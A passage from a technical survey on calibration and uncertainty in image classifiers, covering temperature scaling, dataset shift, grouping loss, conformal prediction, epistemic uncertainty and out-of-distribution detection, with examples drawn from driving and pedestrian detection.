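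Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that fits a separate weight for every pair of classes, did worse than a single temperature. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and left the 110-layer network with an ECE of 25.49%, higher than with no correction. Most of the original miscalibration was uniform overconfidence, which a single temperature was enough to remove.

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image networks from 16 families and found that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated, although some researchers had expected this from the earlier results. Several recent families, including the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. The amount of training data did not explain the difference. When one network's pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about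 1.85%.

Some newer networks are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones on ImageNet. The newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence was too low, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer. The study did not establish the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the design, the pretraining or the regularization.

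A network can also be fairly well calibrated on tasks it was not specifically trained for. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that simply matches images to class names had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.43% and an accuracy of 74.3% across ten image datasets.

After temperature scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNet photographs similar to the training data was about 2% in both 2017 and 2025, although the networks had been overconfident in 2017 and underconfident in 2025. The comparison is approximate because the bins and networks differed, but it suggests that the large errors before scaling came from particular ways of building and training networks rather than from neural networks in general.

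### Changed conditions

All the temperature scaling figures so far come from test images of the same kind as the held-out images. Ovadia and colleagues began the systematic study of other conditions in 2019. Minderer and colleagues report that the 2019 study found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate as images differ more from the training data, and that a correction that helps on familiar data does not necessarily help elsewhere. They saw the same deterioration on ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other damage, but it was slower in the Vision Transformer and one other recent model family.

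Hekler and colleagues tested networks on images with 19 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The older networks became more overconfident as the damage increased. The newer ones also became less accurate, but their ECE fell. Damage tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset the underconfidence these networks had started with. A low ECE on damaged images can therefore be a coincidence.

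Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on damaged images. For EVA, one of the newer networks, a temperature fitted on clean images made the expected calibration error (ECE) 1.8 percentage points higher than with no correction at the second-highest severity, and 3.4 points higher at the highest. The newer networks' advantage also did not carry over to medical images. After further training on photographs of skin lesions, every network's ECE rose with the severity of the damage. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar pictures, not from the networks' design.

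Artificial damage to images may poorly represent the changes that occur in practice. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as a different mammography scanner or a different procedure for staining tissue. Networks that started from a foundation model (a large network with broad preliminary training) were better calibrated under these changes than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied.

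Researchers also found a simple way to improve calibration in single networks. When fitting the temperature, they added pictures of textures unrelated to the task, equal in number to about a tenth of the held-out images. This worked at least as well as a method designed for changed conditions, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images, so a developer has to decide which conditions matter more. For ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, adding the textures often worsened calibration under both conditions.

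Calibration is harder still when the network's own mistakes affect its later inputs. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, drove a small physical car around a track while a network predicted from the camera image whether the car would stay safe. They tested it in darkness, with a blurred image, with biased steering and with delayed processing, none of which had occurred in training. The best existing method had an average ECE of 18.4%. Making the temperature depend on how unusual the situation looked reduced this to 11.6%. Measuring unusualness from the image alone gave most of the benefit, even for the steering and delay faults, because the camera view soon becomes unusual when a car drifts off course. An error of 11.6% is still several times what temperature scaling leaves on familiar photographs.

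### A calibrated group with miscalibrated parts

Suppose a detector makes 600 predictions at a confidence of 0.90. Of these, 500 come from daytime images and are 98% correct, and 100 come from night images and are 50% correct. That makes 490 + 50 = 540 correct predictions, or exactly 90%. The detector is perfectly calibrated at this confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But its error rate on night images is 50%, while its stated confidence implies 10%.

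When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the average Brier score is 0.090, and none of it is calibration loss. If lighting is all that distinguishes the images, 0.032 is grouping loss and 0.058 is irreducible. Temperature scaling and other corrections that use only the confidence don't help here, because all 600 predictions have the same confidence and would still share a single value after the correction.

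Perez-Lebel and colleagues devised a way to detect such hidden differences without knowing in advance that lighting matters. They take all predictions with similar confidence and use a simple algorithm to split them into regions based on the network's internal representation of the images. They find the split on one half of the data and measure each region's accuracy on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half aren't mistaken for real differences. After correcting for the width of the confidence bins, they use any remaining difference between regions to calculate a lower bound on the grouping loss.

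They applied this to 15 image networks and found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, they found a substantial amount in most networks. One version of ConvNeXt remained strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another even after a correction had calibrated it overall. The low result on ordinary photographs is weaker evidence than the high one on ImageNet-R, since a minimum close to zero does not rule out differences the algorithm missed.

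Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a partial remedy. It requires calibration overall and within every subgroup that an efficient computation can identify from the input. If day and night images are among these subgroups, the detector has to report about 0.98 by day and 0.50 by night. Developers still need enough labelled examples from each subgroup, and the method does not account for differences that no efficient computation can identify or that the image does not show. Multicalibration also corrects only the stated confidence, so the detector may still be wrong on about half of the night images.

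### What developers can guarantee

Good test results do not amount to a guarantee. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, ask when a developer can promise calibration without assuming anything about how inputs and labels are distributed. They consider two-class problems and require only that the held-out examples and future inputs come independently from the same source. If $h(X)$ is the corrected probability and $Y$ is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, the promise has the form

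$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h(X)] - h(X)\,\big| \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for every network and every distribution. In words, the stated probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true frequency, except with a probability of at most $\alpha$.

They prove that temperature scaling cannot achieve this with an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks to zero, however many held-out examples there are. The same holds for any correction that always turns different scores into different probabilities. For an ordinary network with a continuous output, $\varepsilon$ cannot fall below $(0.5 - \alpha)/2$, which is 0.2 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Such a network gives almost every image a different score, so the developer has seen at most one label at any exact score and cannot tell from it whether the outcome is an even chance or a certainty.

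Histogram binning avoids the problem by giving up detail. It replaces every score in a bin with the share of pedestrians among the held-out examples in that bin. With $B$ bins, $N_b$ examples in bin $b$ and a variance $\hat{V}_b$ of their labels, the reported share differs from the true one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}_b \ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}$$

in all bins at once, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For ten bins and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, a bin with 1,000 examples, 90% of them pedestrians, gives a margin of about 0.05. With 10,000 examples the margin is 0.012. (Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of a probability, also comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the distribution.)

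Measurements on familiar photographs show that temperature scaling often does well. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't imply that the method will do badly on any particular data set, but the measurements don't extend to every possible distribution. The guarantee for binning covers only the average of each bin, so a bin that mixes 500 day images with 100 night images can satisfy it perfectly even if the stated confidence is wrong for both groups.

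Both results assume that the source of the data stays the same. If the car moves to a region where half of the images at confidence 0.90 are taken at night instead of a sixth, the detector is right only 74% of the time at that confidence, although its accuracy by day and by night has not changed. Gupta and colleagues show that a developer who knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become can correct for such a change by weighting the old examples. Here each night image would count three times and each day image 0.6 times, which gives the new accuracy of 0.74. The guarantee also holds in the long run if the developer can estimate these ratios reliably from unlabelled images. It fails for a condition that never occurred in the old data, because there are no examples of it to weight.

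### Which miscalibration is a development fault

Uniform overconfidence or underconfidence on familiar data is a development fault. Correcting it takes some held-out images and, as Guo and colleagues report, a fraction of a second of computing. If a company ships a detector with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9% when it could have reached 2%, it has left in a correctable defect, and engineers would call the resulting failures systematic. Miscalibration in the day and night detector is also a development fault once someone has reason to think that lighting matters, because its developers can then count errors separately for each kind of image and fit a separate temperature to each.

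Miscalibration under conditions absent from the data is different, because no correction fitted to the old images can be relied on there. A correction can even make the miscalibration worse, as EVA shows. Like the missed mattress, this failure is inherent given the data set, but not inherent to the task. Developers are still responsible for the decision to let a car drive in conditions for which nobody has checked its confidence.

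When data are sparse, matching the observed frequency conflicts with being cautious, and no choice of method resolves this. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) gives the example of someone who has seen a single example of a situation, and it was a pedestrian. The observed frequency, which calibration tests use as their standard, puts the probability of a pedestrian at 1. An estimate that starts from even odds gives 2/3, which is more cautious but biased. The two estimates agree when there are many examples, so the conflict matters mainly in rare situations.

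Grefsrud and colleagues also tested six methods on artificial two-class data. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four that used neural networks consistently gave higher uncertainty for points far from the training data. This problem barely affects an average over a whole test set, because nearly all the test points lie where training examples are plentiful.

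## What data can reveal about a single prediction

Calibration describes averages over many images, but a braking system acts on one image at a time, so its designers would like a guarantee about each image. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly how much of such a guarantee a finite set of examples can support.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained model into a range, or a set of classes, that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version called split conformal prediction. For a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle, it works like this:

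1. The developers train the network on part of their data and hold back $n$ examples.
2. For each held-back example they record the residual, which is the absolute difference between the estimated and the true distance.
3. They choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the residuals from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. Its value is $q$.
4. For every new image, the system reports the range from $q$ below the network's estimate to $q$ above it.

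Suppose the nine residuals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.5 metres. With a miss rate of 0.2, the position is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, so $q$ is the eighth-smallest residual, 2.0 metres. If the network predicts that the next obstacle is 24 metres away, the system reports 22 to 26 metres.

The method guarantees that

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y \in \hat{C}(X)\} \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every distribution of the data,}$$

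where $X$ is the new input, $Y$ the true value and $\hat{C}(X)$ the reported range. The proof is short. The new residual is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking of old and new residuals together, so it lands in the first eight with a probability of at least 80%. The quality of the network plays no part in this, though a poor network produces wide ranges. A miss rate of 5% would call for the tenth of nine residuals, which doesn't exist, and the range would be infinite. At least 19 held-back examples are necessary for that rate.

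For a classifier, the residual can be one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and the output is the set of all classes whose residual would be at most $q$ if they were correct. The detector that missed the pedestrian on the wet evening gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.03, so the set includes that class only if $q$ is at least 0.97. If $q$ were 0.90, the set would contain "background" alone. The guarantee would still hold, because it allows for a share of misses and doesn't restrict which inputs they occur on.

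The guarantee assumes that the held-back examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but video frames often are not, because frames from one drive resemble each other more than they resemble frames from the next. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) applies conformal calibration to predictions of whether a racing car will stay on its track. The system forecasts future camera images, and small forecasting errors compound until those images no longer resemble the training data. The system therefore keeps adapting its safety evaluator to the images it receives.

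### Coverage for every input

The probability in the guarantee is an average over inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. A patient would prefer conditional coverage:

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y \in \hat{C}(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every distribution and almost every } x.$$

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method achieves this. In the form that Barber and colleagues give the result, any method with conditional coverage satisfies

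$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{length of } \hat{C}(x)\big] = \infty$$

at almost every input $x$ that has no positive probability of its own. Since exactly the same camera image practically never occurs twice, the exception doesn't help a car.

Data can't rule out an unexpected value at one particular input. Suppose a method has 1,000 examples and reports 22 to 26 metres for image $x$. Now imagine a second world that differs only in a tiny set of images around $x$, where the true distance is 5 metres. If this set has a total probability of one in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 examples comes from it, in which case the method gets the same data and reports the same range. To guarantee 95% coverage for $x$ in both worlds, the range has to include 5 metres about 95% of the time. The same is true of every other distance, so the average length of the range is infinite. Even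 if the developers know that distances lie between 0 and 200 metres, the average length is still about 190 metres.

For the pedestrian detector, the argument implies that each of the three classes must be in the set about 95% of the time, so the average set holds about 2.85 classes. A program that ignores the camera could achieve this by outputting all three classes 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

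Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement. They asked for coverage within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. There is a crude way to get this: a method that misses only 0.5% of all inputs can't miss more than 5% of any group that makes up a tenth of them. In general, an overall miss rate of $\alpha\delta$ is enough. Their main theorem is that nothing essentially better exists. If no single input has positive probability, then

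$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{length of } \hat{C}(X)\big] \;\ge\; \inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L(1 - c\alpha\delta),$$

where $L(1-\beta)$ is the shortest average length that someone who knew the true distribution would need for an overall miss rate of $\beta$. At $c = 1$ the right-hand side is the length that the crude method needs. Smaller values of $c$ allow for methods that sometimes return an empty range.

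How much longer the ranges become depends on the errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution of constant width, protecting every group of at least 10% makes the ranges 43% longer than ordinary 95% ranges, and protecting every group of at least 0.1% roughly doubles their length. That may be tolerable, but split conformal prediction then needs at least 199 held-back examples for the 10% threshold and 19,999 for the 0.1% threshold, and it lengthens the ranges for easy and difficult images alike.

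Developers can get more useful guarantees if they name the groups in advance. For example, they can calibrate separately for day, night and rain, with at least 19 examples of each for a 5% miss rate. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the widest range obtained from any sufficiently large group that contains the image. How much wider the ranges become depends on how rich the collection of groups is. This is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If this dimension is far below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, the ranges are close to the best of their kind. For common collections with a dimension of at least $2n+2$, no method that meets a slightly stricter version of the requirement can do better than the crude method. Groups of the form "all images within some distance of this one" have a dimension one higher than the number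 of input values. A colour image with a million pixels has three million values, so the negative result applies to any data set of fewer than about 1.5 million images. A few named conditions such as rain or darkness are a much smaller collection.

Developers can also assume that outcomes change gradually between neighbouring inputs. Methods can then achieve coverage at each input as the amount of data grows without limit, but the argument about surprises shows that no finite data set can confirm the assumption everywhere.

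Later theory has not removed this limit. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions, even locating the median outcome for a given input is as hard as predicting the outcome itself. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) treats exact conditional coverage as impossible and uses a relaxed target instead.

### Fair coins and fixed coins

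When a detector reports a 50% probability of a pedestrian, that probability may be correct for every such image or for none of them. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) explain this with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A predictor might report a 50% probability of heads because it has identified the coin as fair, or because it can't distinguish between coins with opposite biases. In the extreme case, half of the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. Uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatoric, while uncertainty about which kind of biased coin is being tossed is epistemic.

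Suppose the training data contain one toss of each coin. Half of the tosses are heads in either case. A network that reports a probability $p$ of heads has an average log loss of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

for fair coins and for the mixture of fixed coins alike. The lowest value is 0.693, at $p = 0.5$. A million more coins wouldn't help, because both sources produce the same data.

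With two tosses of each coin, the difference is obvious:

| Two tosses of one coin | Fair coins | Mixture of fixed coins |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% |

A single mismatched pair rules out the fixed coins, while fair coins have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten matching pairs in a row. The two sources can now also produce different losses. A network that assigns 25% to each of the four possible pairs has a log loss of 1.386 on both sources. If it instead assigns 50% to each of the two matching pairs, its log loss falls to 0.693 on the fixed coins but becomes infinite at the first mismatch from a fair coin.

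The distinction doesn't affect an immediate decision to brake, since the chance of a pedestrian is 50% either way. It matters for what the car does next, because a second sensor or a closer look helps only with the fixed coins.

### Training a network to report its own ignorance

Some networks are designed to make this distinction in a single output. They output a distribution over possible probabilities, called a second-order distribution, rather than one probability. A narrow peak at 0.5 would represent a coin known to be fair, and half the weight at 0 and half at 1 would represent the fixed coins. Evidential networks, the best-known type, learn such distributions by minimising a loss on ordinary data with one label per example.

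Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that minimising the usual losses doesn't train a network to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. At a minimum, they required that this uncertainty shrink on average as examples accumulate and disappear with unlimited data, leaving all the weight on the true probability.

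The simplest loss draws a probability $\theta$ from the reported distribution $Q$, scores it against the label $y$ and averages:

$$L_2(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[L_1(\theta, y)\big].$$

For the Brier score and the log loss, replacing a spread-out distribution with its average never increases the average loss. For example, after one head and one tail, a distribution spread evenly from 0 to 1 has an average Brier score of 0.33 (counting one term per toss), while a single point at 0.5 scores 0.25. The best report therefore expresses complete certainty about the probability of heads, even after only two tosses.

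Developers counteract this with a penalty on distributions that are far from uniform, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues proved that if $\lambda$ is too small, the network's output shows no uncertainty regardless of the sample size, and if it is too large, the uncertainty never disappears. Their simulations measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. For a fair coin, the best output had an uncertainty of 0 after only ten tosses with $\lambda$ at 0.00001, but still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses with $\lambda$ at 10.

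The theorems do not rule out a workable range of $\lambda$ between "too small" and "too large". In the simulations, intermediate settings behaved roughly as one would want. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the value fell from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. But the reported uncertainty depended heavily on $\lambda$, and after 100,000 tosses it was nearly the same for a fair coin as for one that lands heads 5% of the time. A developer could lower $\lambda$ as the data grow, but would then be setting the uncertainty by hand.

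*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same researchers, examines whether any other loss could work. It extends the idea of a proper scoring rule to second-order reports. A loss is proper if a learner with belief $Q$ can never expect to do better than by reporting $Q$, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The paper's theorem for classification shows that a loss can't be proper if it meets either of two sets of conditions. The first set covers losses that fall exactly when the average probability of the observed label rises, and the second covers certain losses that favour flatter distributions. The paper acknowledges that the two sets don't cover every loss, and it includes a similar theorem for numerical predictions.

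Taken literally, the theorem's first part claims too much. The Brier score of the average probability meets its conditions, and an honest report does minimise that score. However, so does every other report with the same average, so the score is not strictly proper. That weakness is unavoidable when each case has one label, because the expected loss from reporting $\hat{Q}$ while believing $Q$ is

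$$\sum_y \bar{p}_Q(y)\, L_2(\hat{Q}, y),$$

where $\bar{p}_Q(y)$ is the average probability of label $y$ under $Q$. Only the average of the belief appears in it. The belief that a coin is fair and the belief that it is one of two fixed coins both average 50%, so whichever report is best for one is equally good for the other. No loss for single labels can be strictly proper, however ingenious it is.

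Evidential networks may still be useful for ranking inputs by difficulty, but the data do not determine the scale of their epistemic uncertainty estimates. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before any data arrive.

### Two labels per case

Johnson and colleagues change the data instead. They train a network to predict two independent labels for the same input and let it see the first before it predicts the second. If it already knows the true probabilities, the first label tells it nothing new. Any change in its prediction therefore indicates something it didn't know. For a label $y$, the estimated variance of the true probability around the network's prediction is

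$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \text{ second} \mid y \text{ first}) - p(y)\,\big].$$

For fair coins, the probability of heads stays at 0.5 after a first head, so $V$ is 0. For the fixed coins, it rises to 1, so $V$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The square root of $V$ is then 0.5, which is how far the prediction is from the true probabilities of 0 and 1.

If the network is calibrated on pairs, its stated probability differs from the true one by $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ or more in at most a fraction $\beta$ of cases. If $V$ is 0.0005, for example, the stated probability is within 0.1 of the true one in at least 95% of cases. For two-class problems, Johnson and colleagues prove a version that works even for a badly calibrated network, provided the developers have held-out pairs from the same source as the future inputs. Using pairs avoids an earlier proof that such bounds are impossible with single labels.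 The bound still doesn't give a guarantee for each input, because $\beta$ is a fraction of all inputs.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The networks had to predict what share of people chose each label and estimate their own squared error. A harder version of the test added classes and scrambled the centre of each picture.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
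|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Paired labels, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Paired labels, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design that approximates a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model. On the harder version, the ensemble's actual error nearly tripled, but its estimate didn't change. With paired labels, the estimates rose along with the errors. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the results don't extend to new conditions.

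*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises this to $k$ labels per input. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs, with no assumption about the source of the data. Two labels per input are enough if one measures uncertainty by the Brier score. Two labels with a true probability $\theta$ disagree with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$, so half the disagreement rate is the aleatoric part. This part is 0.25 for the fair coins and 0 for the fixed ones.

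Recovering the whole distribution takes many more labels. With $k$ labels per input and $m$ classes, the theorem adds an error of up to $m/(2\sqrt{k})$, which is still 0.1 for two classes and 100 labels per input. Learning only the pattern of label pairs to within 0.1, with 95% certainty, takes about 1,000 examples with two labels each for every group of inputs that the predictor treats alike.

Both methods assume that a second independent label exists. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once. Whether a particular person steps off a kerb at a given moment can also be observed only once. Two annotators can label the same image, but their agreement only shows that they see the same thing in it. If fog hides a pedestrian, both will write "background" and agree on the wrong label.

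### Bayesian networks and ensembles

Bayesian neural networks were built to represent epistemic uncertainty when each input has a single label. The developer starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses the training data to update it to a posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data. To assess an image, the system samples several sets of weights from the posterior, runs the image through each resulting network and compares the predictions. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for large networks, so developers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs one network repeatedly, switching off randomly chosen units each time. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights.

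If each network reports a probability $\theta$, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta) = \text{average of } \theta(1-\theta) + \text{variance of } \theta.$$

If two networks report 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance is 0.25, of which the method counts 0.09 as aleatoric and 0.16 as epistemic. If both report 0.5, it counts all 0.25 as aleatoric. When networks trained on single labels can't tell the fixed coins apart, every member of an ensemble settles on 0.5 given enough data, and their agreement looks like knowledge. A Bayesian network could avoid this only if its prior already allowed for hidden types of coin.

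The usual justification for Bayesian methods is that the posterior converges to the truth as data accumulate. Ahdritz and colleagues note that this requires the chosen family of models to contain the true probabilities and the computation to be approximately right. Developers often can't test the first condition. In a simple simulated problem, Johnson and colleagues found that an ensemble and a Gaussian process both became confident in a wrong answer where their assumptions didn't fit.

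Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, identify two further gaps. The first is that an ensemble trained on one data set reflects the randomness of training but not how the prediction would change with a different sample of data. They measured the missing part by training 200 networks on an artificial problem, ten on each of 20 fresh data sets. A ten-member ensemble understated the resulting variation, as did the other methods they tried. The second gap is bias, meaning errors that all the networks share. Where the true curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, the ensemble's members made the same mistake. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was then high and that of epistemic uncertainty low, so an engineer would have concluded that more data couldn't help, when the networks had in fact not learned the curve.

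They advise developers of safety-critical systems to check for bias separately on held-out data, to combine several methods, and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating estimates as lower bounds isn't safe for every method, since the evidential network in Johnson and colleagues' simulation gave high uncertainty in a region it had fitted well.

Choosing between methods by experiment is also difficult, because the result depends on the test. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10H by how well their estimates flagged unfamiliar inputs, selected examples worth labelling, and tracked regret, which is the part of the error on a specific input that a better model could remove. The ranking by regret was largely unlike the other two, and each ranking was stable across random seeds. A method that flags unfamiliar images well may therefore be a poor guide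 to how much the network's answer on a familiar one could improve.

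## Inputs unlike the training data and how their detection is measured

A car can avoid acting on an answer about an unfamiliar image only if some part of the system detects that the image is unfamiliar. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where "distribution" means the source of the training data. They have built dozens of detectors but define "unfamiliar" in different ways.

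### What counts as unfamiliar

Suppose a European car has a network that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is a new kind of object that fits none of the network's classes. If all the training images show daylight, a stop sign at night is a familiar object under new conditions. A stop sign blurred by a failing camera is a corrupted input. The network should give no answer for the Chinese sign, but it should still read the stop sign at night, and the blurred one too if enough of it is visible. A detector that rejected all of these images would discard correct readings whenever the car drove at night.

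*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a large benchmark for OOD detection in images, counts only new classes as OOD. A detector should therefore accept a blurry photograph of a dog if dogs are a training class. The paper's formal definition is broader and covers any distribution with nearly all of its probability where the training distribution has almost none. Taken literally, this includes dogs photographed at night if the training photographs all show daylight.

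Safety engineers draw the boundary at the edge of a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, because their claims about the system hold only within it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) places a Chinese sign outside the ODD of a car designed for Europe. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered by the data. The network may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose unsuitable training settings. The paper calls all three cases out-of-distribution (OOD), but the first calls for restricting where the car drives, the second for collecting more images and the third for retraining the network.

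### Why confidence can rise far from the data

The best-understood failure on unfamiliar inputs belongs to ReLU networks, in which each unit either outputs zero or passes its input through. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if one multiplies almost any input by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence approaches 1. The argument has four steps:

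1. As long as no unit switches between zero and passing its input through, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
2. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights.
3. These regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can't re-enter it. The path must eventually stay in a single region for good.
4. In that region every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical weights, the gaps between their scores grow without limit, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence approaching 1.

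A network with one input $x$ and two classes whose scores differ by $3x$ has a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.953, at $x = 1$. At $x = 10$ its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-30})$, about one part in ten trillion below 1. If all the training data lie between −1 and 1, the network is most confident outside the range of its training data. Temperature scaling doesn't help. A temperature of 2 halves the score difference at $x = 10$ from 30 to 15, which still gives a confidence of 0.9999997.

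The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Laboratory values and sensor readings can become very large, but pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues note that the result doesn't apply directly to images. Images can still produce a milder version of the failure. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, took 200 images of random noise and searched around each one for the variation that gave the network's highest confidence. With ordinary networks, every search found a variation with confidence above the median for real test images.

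Averaging several networks doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) proves that the usual uncertainty measures for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout settle at fixed values as a single input feature grows without limit, provided that the feature still affects every score. These values may be high. For example, if two networks settle on opposite classes, their average prediction is 0.5 and their disagreement is at its maximum. But whether they settle on opposite classes depends on how their scores happen to extrapolate linearly beyond the data.

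Grefsrud and colleagues tested this with data simple enough that they knew the true probabilities. Each point had two coordinates, and the two classes overlapped in rings around a centre. Most training points lay within 30 units of the centre in one data set and within 20 in the other. They trained neural networks on between 250 and 10,000 points, then tested them on points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from the centre. They trained each type of network 20 times and kept the best run.

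At the distant points, the two kinds of ensemble and the dropout network gave almost all the probability to one class, with an estimated uncertainty near zero, except for one ensemble at one training set size. The evidential network was less extreme on one data set, where its probabilities averaged about 0.9. A Gaussian process, which relies on distances to the training points, gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty. The sixth method, a statistical mixture model, also gave high uncertainty, but its probabilities drifted towards 1 as the training data grew, possibly because of a numerical fault.

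In one of the data sets, the networks' straight-line extrapolation happened to match the true probabilities at the edge of the data, so their extreme confidence was not always wrong, but the training data did not justify it. Replacing ReLU units with a bounded alternative sometimes raised the uncertainty at distant points without reducing accuracy. When the researchers made the two classes identical, so that 0.5 was the right answer everywhere, some evidential networks output 0.5 far from the data. Their uncertainty was still close to zero, so it could not have served as a warning. The study covers only three artificial data sets, and the researchers warn against generalising from them.

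### What it costs to bound the confidence

Confidence grows without limit only in some network designs. Hein and colleagues proved that it does not do so in radial basis function networks, which compute each score from terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives each class nearly the same probability.

Developers can also repair an existing ReLU network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights of the last layer with a normal distribution around them. For two classes, they divide the difference between the scores, $f(x)$, by a term that grows with its variance $v(x)$:

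$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z(x)|}}$$

In the example, $f(x) = 3x$. If the slope of 3 has a standard deviation of $s$, then $v(x) = s^2x^2$. The numerator and the denominator now both grow in proportion to $x$, so the confidence levels off:

| Standard deviation of the slope | Confidence at $x = 1$ | Confidence at $x = 10$ | Limit |
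|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 0.953 | almost 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.927 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

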